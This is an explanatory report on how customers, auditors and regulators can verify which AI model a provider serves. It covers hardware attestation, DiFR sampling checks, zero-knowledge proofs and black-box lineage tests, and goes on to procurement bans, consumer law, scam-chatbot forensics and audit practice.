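Some processors and graphics chips can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or alter, called a *trusted execution environment*. The hardware can also sign a statement of what it loaded there, which is known as *attestation*. Based on the design that Cai and colleagues describe, the bank's supplier could use it like this:

1. The supplier starts a protected virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts, and connects it to a graphics chip in a matching protected mode.
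2. The processor records hashes of the software that starts the machine. That software then checks the disk, including the program that runs the model.
3. The program computes a hash of the model's weights and checks that it matches the hash recorded for that model name.
4. The program creates a cryptographic key inside the protected machine. The bank uses it to confirm that it is talking to this program and to encrypt its questions.
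5. The hardware signs a report containing the measurements. The bank checks the signature, which traces back to the chip's manufacturer, and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

For an open model such as Llama, anyone can calculate the expected hash of the weights. For a closed model, the bank can confirm that the weights haven't changed since last month, which would help it detect silent updates. But it can't tell whether the original weights were the right ones unless the developer publishes a hash.

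The bank no longer has to take the supplier's word for which weights are in use, but it has to trust the chip makers. According to Song, this means trusting their signing keys, their firmware and their chips' resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing. Someone also has to read the source code of the program that runs the model, because a valid signature shows which program is running but not that it does what the supplier says.

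The extra overhead is modest. Cai and colleagues measured it for a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. Chrapek and Copik (2025) also used H100s in *Confidential LLM Inference*, and Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

| Study | Conditions | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | H100, one request at a time | 15.4% |
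| Cai and colleagues | H100, 64 requests at once | 2.9% |
| Chrapek and Copik | H100 | 4–8%, less with larger batches and inputs |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, well configured | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, standard software | 30–40% |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they measured speed without testing whether the protection holds. Still, in all three studies, a busy, well-configured service lost only a few percent of its speed. The larger obstacle is that the provider needs the right chips and must be willing to offer attestation. Song notes that the scheme doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

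### DiFR: repeating the calculation with the same random numbers

DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025, needs no special hardware. The tester has a copy of the weights and knows the *seed*, the number from which the provider's software generates its random choices. With both, the tester can work out which token the model should have picked at each point in the reply.

Many programs choose a token by adding a random number gᵢ, scaled by the temperature T, to each token's score zᵢ and taking the highest total:

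chosen token = the i with the largest zᵢ + T × gᵢ

This gives each token the same probability as the usual temperature formula. Suppose the bank's chatbot has three possible next words, and T is 1:

| Word | Score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| fee | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| charge | 1.80 | 0.35 | 2.15 |
| cost | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 |

The tester's copy picks "charge". If the supplier's reply has "fee", the gap is 0.05, which rounding could explain. If it has "cost", the gap is 1.05, and rounding is a much less likely explanation. DiFR caps very large gaps, averages all the gaps over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from set-ups the tester considers honest.

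In the researchers' experiments with honest providers, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The table shows the AUC for several changes to Qwen3-30B-A3B. The *KV cache* stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens.

| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
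| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

DiFR can detect 4-bit weights from a few hundred tokens, perhaps a single long reply. The small temperature change was hard to detect because an honest provider's use of a different type of chip had a similar effect. When the tester used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect that change too.

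DiFR also takes fairly little compute. The tester can feed in the finished reply and check every token in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating the text, while the rank-based test needs 100 new local replies for every prompt.

A variant called Activation-DiFR compares compressed samples of the model's internal calculations, which the provider must send with the reply. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and doesn't need a shared seed. However, it can confirm only that the promised model processed the text, which a different model could have written.

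DiFR's main limitation is that the tester needs the model's weights. A customer can check Llama this way but not Claude or GPT, although their developers could check their own servers. The provider also has to accept a seed from the customer and say exactly how its software uses that seed.

A model makes no random choices at temperature zero, so a tester can check open models without a seed. Karvonen and colleagues tested five providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to those of the full 16-bit model, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three were further away, but two of them used an older chat format and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. These results cover only temperature zero, and most customers use other settings.

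### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a reply without giving the customer the model's weights. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights, so it can't change them later unnoticed. With each reply, it sends a proof that the committed model produces this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the calculation, and a *zero-knowledge* proof also keeps the weights secret.

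In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that makes zero-knowledge proofs. Anthropic's researchers demonstrated it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion parameters. According to Song, making a proof takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to process the same text as input.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system that takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. For a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B, the proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, and Solberg puts the cost of such a request at 6.4 cents. Older systems were far slower. Karvonen and colleagues cite one that took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparation.

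By default, FlashProve checks only one token, and it doesn't check the random sampling. Solberg points out that it would also accept a reply the provider had cut short. Sable checks every token, the sampling and the stopping point, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so it suits only open models. The proofs are also large, at about 141 megabytes for the 4,096-token request above.

Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes its behavior slightly. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the ordinary version 86.3% of the time. The provider has to serve this altered version to customers, or the proof won't apply to what they receive.

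Song proposes proving the model's ordinary calculation by checking random parts of it. Under the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the calculation wrong and still pass. A stricter limit is possible but takes more computing, and the main demonstration took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) suggests that providers prove a small random sample of replies rather than every one. Suppose the bank's supplier diverts a tenth of requests, and the bank chooses 50 replies at random after receiving them. The chance that all 50 came from the promised model is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At Sable's price, 50 proofs would cost $3.20. If a provider proved one request in 1,000 at 50 times the normal cost, its computing bill would rise by about 5%.

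### From one model to a whole product

| Method | What a pass shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only test | The replies resembled the promised model's | Close variants, and requests unlike the probes |
| Trusted hardware | A known program loaded weights with a known hash | Flaws in the chips, and anything outside the protected machine |
| DiFR | The promised weights, settings and seed give nearly the same tokens | Models whose weights the tester doesn't have |
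| Cryptographic proof | The committed model produces this output from this input | Where the input came from, and what happened to the output afterwards |

When the bank's customer asks about the £12 fee, a proof could confirm that model A wrote a particular paragraph from a particular prompt. It wouldn't show that the search step had found the current fee schedule, or that the paragraph reached the customer unchanged. If a second model rewrote the answer, the bank would need another proof for that model and a way to show that its input was the first model's output. Song's design covers hidden system prompts, but not the truth of information from outside tools or text written by other models.

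Trusted hardware could cover more of the product if the bank ran the router, both models and the filter inside protected machines and published the code. But the customer sees only a chat window, so the bank would have to pass on the signed reports in a form the customer's software could check.

None of these cooperative methods reveals a model's ancestry. Further training changes the weights, and any change gives them a completely different hash. Even if Cursor had proved that every Composer 2 reply came from the weights it had committed to, customers wouldn't have learned that the model was built on Kimi K2.5.

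## What auditors and regulators can do with a match

Some governments now want to know a model's ancestry as well as its identity. In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes several of the report's 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and creating an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product.

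### Banning a model and its descendants

A ban that covered only a model's original name would be easy to get around. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

One ban already in force tries to reach such products. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes an order from the Department of Homeland Security that tells federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove the ones they have. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations." That phrase could apply to very different things:

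| Product | Could replies reveal the link? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot that sends questions to DeepSeek's servers | Usually |
| A chatbot that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers | Usually, but it would look much like the first |
| A model that an American company trained further from DeepSeek's weights | Sometimes |
| A model trained from scratch on DeepSeek's replies | Perhaps, but a tester could mistake it for a derived model |
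| An ordinary program whose developers used DeepSeek to write code | No |

The first two differ in where the data goes, which was also the open question about the Federal Register's search tool. The last contains no language model.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has had similar trouble with definitions. Its March 2026 draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States." According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the draft also banned any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Composer 2 would have failed that test because of Kimi K2.5, no matter how much training Cursor added.

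GSA softened the rule in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that contractors would have to "maximize" their use of models that US companies develop, manage and operate. They could use incidental foreign parts, such as open-source components, if these posed no security or foreign-control risks. A base model with a trillion parameters probably wouldn't count as incidental, but Cursor could argue that it had developed Composer 2 itself.

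The revised clause also gives separate duties to the model's developer, the company that runs it, the company that adapts it, and the company that delivers the finished product. For Composer 2, Moonshot would be the developer, Fireworks would run the model, and Cursor would both adapt it and deliver the product. A match with Kimi would be evidence only about the developer. The clause also exempts contractors from disclosing model weights, so an agency couldn't use it to demand a direct comparison of the weights, which is the most reliable lineage test.

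A black-box match can give an agency good reason to suspect that a contractor is using a banned model with little alteration. It is much less useful for detecting derived models, since black-box lineage tests miss most of them.

Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that neither banning Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. If an agency's rules depended on a model's behavior instead of its origin, auditors could test that behavior directly without establishing the model's ancestry.

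### False claims to customers

A customer who pays for GPT-5 and gets something else has a simpler case, because nobody has to name the other model. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decision. It doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. The FTC expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it.

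The closest well-known case concerned what an underlying model could do, rather than which model it was. In 2025 the FTC settled with Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests on general text had found only 53% accuracy, and that the underlying model's training suited it only to academic writing. Workado had told customers that the tool was developed using a much wider range of text.

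A similar argument could apply to the resellers whose Gemini-2.5-flash did badly on medical exam questions, even if they served the right model with its reasoning turned off. A customer who wasn't told this could still argue that the name was misleading, and the exam scores would support that claim better than an identity test would.

A black-box test can show that a reseller's replies don't match the official model's, but it usually can't rule out every innocent cause. Under EU consumer law, a court or authority can require a trader to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as false if the trader's evidence is inadequate. A mismatch might justify that demand, and a reseller that buys GPT-5 from OpenAI should have the invoices. But these rules protect consumers, so a bank that buys from a reseller would have to rely on its contract or on other laws.

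A company that doesn't name the model behind its product hasn't made a false claim about it. The omission can still mislead, but a regulator would have to show that it mattered to customers.

### The EU's duties to document models

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that provides a *general-purpose* model, which can do a wide range of tasks, must document how it trained and tested the model and give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand what the model can and can't do. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, but they must still publish a summary of the training data.

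Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began a year later. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. None of these duties gives chatbot users a right to know which model they are talking to.

A company that trains a model further may also become a provider. Under a rough test the Commission proposed in guidelines from July 2025, it becomes the provider of the modified model if its own training used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. If Cursor's figures for Composer 2 are right, Cursor used three times as much compute as went into training the base model, which is nine times the threshold. A business that briefly fine-tuned Kimi on its support conversations would stay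 far below the threshold.

If a company tells the AI Office that it trained a model from scratch but the model's replies closely resemble Kimi's, the Office could use the match as a reason to ask for the training records. The records would show the parent model and also how much compute the company used, which no test of replies can measure.

### Tracing scam chatbots

Investigators of online fraud may have only a conversation with a scammer's chatbot to work from. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* describes a way to identify the chatbot's base model without asking strange questions that might alert the scammer. A "detective" model, a small version of Qwen, chats with the chatbot about everyday subjects. A simple classifier then predicts the base model from the chatbot's word choices, character sequences, punctuation and message lengths.

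The researchers collected 240,000 conversations with six base models, using 40 system prompts and 70 topics. The classifier identified the right base model 98% of the time. It distinguished the two sizes of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, with 95% accuracy.

These figures come from chatbots that the researchers built. Real scammers don't reveal their models, so the researchers couldn't check whether the classifier identified real scam bots correctly. The classifier also chooses among only six models and has no "unknown" option. Its test conversations apparently used the same prompts and topics as its training conversations, so a scammer's own prompt could lower its accuracy.

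The method's second part, linking two conversations to the same hidden chatbot, doesn't require knowing the model. On system prompts it hadn't seen before, its AUC was 0.77 with one conversation from each chatbot and 0.94 with 50. The researchers could also test linking on real services:

| Conversations | AUC |
|---|---|
| Five airlines' chatbots, one short excerpt per comparison | 0.87 |
| The same chatbots, 50 excerpts | 0.93 |
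| Suspected scammers on three platforms | 0.96 |
| The same scammers, without messages they had reused | 0.81 |

The researchers removed the airlines' names and replaced flight details, though differences in the airlines' policies may still have helped. The drop from 0.96 to 0.81 shows how much of the first result depended on scammers who repeated a script.

Suppose an investigator compares a new scam bot with 100 known ones, one of which is the same bot. With 50 conversations from each chatbot, one setting found 76% of true links and wrongly linked 7.3% of pairs of different chatbots. At those rates, the investigator would have about a three-in-four chance of finding the right bot, and would also get about seven false matches. These matches would be useful leads, but not enough evidence to accuse anyone.

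The usefulness of a match depends on who can run the base model. Four of the six models in the study are free to download, so if the match is with Llama, the scammer may be running it on their own computer, in which case Meta would have no record of it. The other two, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, run only on the servers of OpenAI and its partners. If the match is right, one of these companies may still have logs that contain the scam messages. Searching the logs for the messages' exact wording could identify the customer's account, and would also confirm or refute the match.

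### From a match to a broken rule

Suppose an agency's contract bans Qwen and any model derived from it, and a test matches a contractor's chatbot with Qwen. To conclude that the contractor broke the contract, the agency has to accept five premises:

1. No model outside the candidate library fits the replies better than Qwen does.
2. The test rarely matches honest products with Qwen.
3. The agency tested what the contractor was supplying while the contract applied.
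4. The resemblance comes from a kind of link that the contract bans.
5. The contractor knew about it, or the contract applies regardless.

If the agency is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, it should be only 59% sure of the conclusion.

The contractor can challenge the match by naming a plausible model that the auditor left out of the library. The nearest entry in a library can be a poor fit: LLMmap matched two GPT-5 endpoints with GLM-4-9B, a much weaker model. The auditor should therefore include Qwen's close relatives and recent releases, and use a method that can return "unknown".

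The contractor can point out that most published error rates come from plain endpoints or simulated products and may not apply to a chatbot with long instructions and a search step. If few contractors break the rule, most accusations can be false even when the false positive rate is low, as in the reseller calculations.

Timing can be disputed even after a serious incident. Ristea and Mavroudis cite reports in December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission and a group of US state attorneys general took action, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which fixed the problem. A contractor could reply that it had replaced Qwen before the contract began, or that the agency had accessed a trial version. Tests on several dates through the agency staff's usual account would resolve part of such a dispute.

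The premise about lineage is the hardest to establish from replies. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research which found that country-of-origin labels can hide a model's upstream dependencies. Resemblance can also mislead, because an American model trained on Qwen's replies might write like Qwen without containing any of its weights. If the contract defines a derived model as one that started from Qwen's weights, only the weights or the training records can establish whether a model is derived.

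The contractor may also not have known, if it rented what it thought was an American model from a supplier that secretly served Qwen. Not knowing may be no defense under a contract that makes it responsible for its suppliers, but it matters under the US False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment to the government. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. If the contractor ignores a match that the agency sends it and keeps certifying that it uses no Chinese model, it will find it harder to plead ignorance.

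### What an audit record should contain

In US federal courts, expert evidence must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that have been reliably applied. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, judges have also considered whether the method has been tested, has a known error rate, and has standards controlling its use. An auditor who may end up in court should prepare for those questions before sending the first probe.

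The record should include every request and reply in full, including failures and refusals, with the date, time, account, settings and any token counts. A summary such as "92% match with Qwen" isn't enough, because the provider can't check it and later researchers can't reanalyze it with better methods. The correction to FLIPS showed that this can matter a lot.

Keeping full records can conflict with privacy. *Black-Box Forensics* recommends removing personal information before storing conversations and stopping a test if private data appears. In the paper's airline tests, the detective model avoided much of the problem by playing a customer with invented names and booking references. An auditor who does the same can keep the replies unedited.

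Auditors should also fix the probes, number of queries and threshold in advance. Otherwise they could try several tests and report the one that gave the result they wanted. An auditor who wants to keep the probes secret can publish a hash of the plan before the test and reveal the plan afterwards. Anyone can then check that it hasn't changed.

Honest controls should resemble the product under test. For a bank's chatbot, that means several known models with banking instructions, retrieved documents and filters. To claim a false positive rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 300 controls, with none falsely flagged.

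A second method adds the most evidence when it relies on a different trait from the first, as in Parikh's case against the endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick. For example, a test of token counts and a test of obscure facts are less likely to fail together than two tests of writing style.

The provider should have a chance to answer before the auditor publishes the result or imposes a penalty. A changelog entry, a hidden prompt or a failed machine may explain the result. The auditor can send the provider the dated replies and ask for specific evidence, such as server settings or supplier invoices for that day. A dishonest provider could use the warning to switch back to the right model, so the auditor should finish collecting replies first and, if the law allows, require the provider to preserve its logs.

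### Choosing whom to inspect

The House committees learned about companies' models mainly by asking the companies. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the committees wrote to Airbnb and Cursor's owner to ask which Chinese models they used, why they had chosen them and what they had said to the models' developers. The committees later received company documents, written answers and internal evaluation records. Probes could not have revealed the companies' reasons or their correspondence with the developers.

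Disclosure is unreliable when a company lies or doesn't know what its supplier is running. Inspectors can learn more by reading server settings and bills, comparing weight files with public ones, and questioning engineers. But this takes time and legal authority, so a regulator can inspect only a few products.

Cheap tests can help a regulator decide which products to inspect. Suppose it oversees 1,000 products, 50 of which secretly use a model derived from a banned one, and it can afford 50 inspections. If it chose at random, it would find two or three of the 50 on average. Suppose it instead began with a lineage test as accurate as ZeroPrint was in Shao and colleagues' comparison, where it caught 36.6% of derived models at a 1% false positive rate. The test would flag about 28 products, about 18 of which would use a derived model. Inspecting all the flagged products would leave about 22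 inspections for others chosen at random.

The test misses most of the violators in this example, but it makes the inspections about seven times as productive. An honest company flagged by mistake faces an inspection instead of a penalty. The random inspections can also find violators who have learned to pass the test, and they show how many violators the test misses. The real gain would probably be smaller if the models were as large or as heavily retrained as Cursor's.

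Richardeau and colleagues suggest that regulators could also use matches to avoid repeating audits. The regulator would store a fingerprint with the results of each full audit and reuse them whenever a deployed product matched the fingerprint. This is riskier than using matches to choose whom to inspect, because a wrong match would exempt a product that nobody had audited. In their test, FLIPS failed to flag most samples from instances missing from its library. They also assume that providers don't try to manipulate the result.

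Tests and disclosure work better together than alone. If contractors had to declare their models in a bill of materials, an auditor could check each product against the declared model instead of searching a library for a match. A false declaration would also be easier to punish than silence. Where providers are willing, attestation by trusted hardware could replace part of the inspection.

### Contract terms and confidentiality

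Outsiders may need permission to test. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have forbidden customers to try to discover the "underlying components" of its services, including its models. It isn't clear that asking for 40 random words breaks such a term, but a company could still close the tester's account or threaten to sue. In the US, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard terms that forbid customers to publish assessments of a product, but it doesn't give them a right to run any test they like.

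Public authorities are in a stronger position to test models than journalists and academics, who usually have to accept the standard terms. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself and demand access to them. An agency or a bank can include a right to test in its contract and specify how many queries it may send and whether it may publish the results.

Companies also have legitimate reasons not to name their models. Naming a model publicly makes it easier to tailor attacks to it and shows competitors what the company is paying for, and the company may have promised its supplier confidentiality. The company could still tell a regulator in private, although customers would then have to trust the regulator or run their own tests. It could also name the developer without giving the version. That would be enough to enforce a ban on Chinese developers, provided the company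 also named the developer of any parent model, but it wouldn't help a buyer who needs to know whether last month's safety test still applies.
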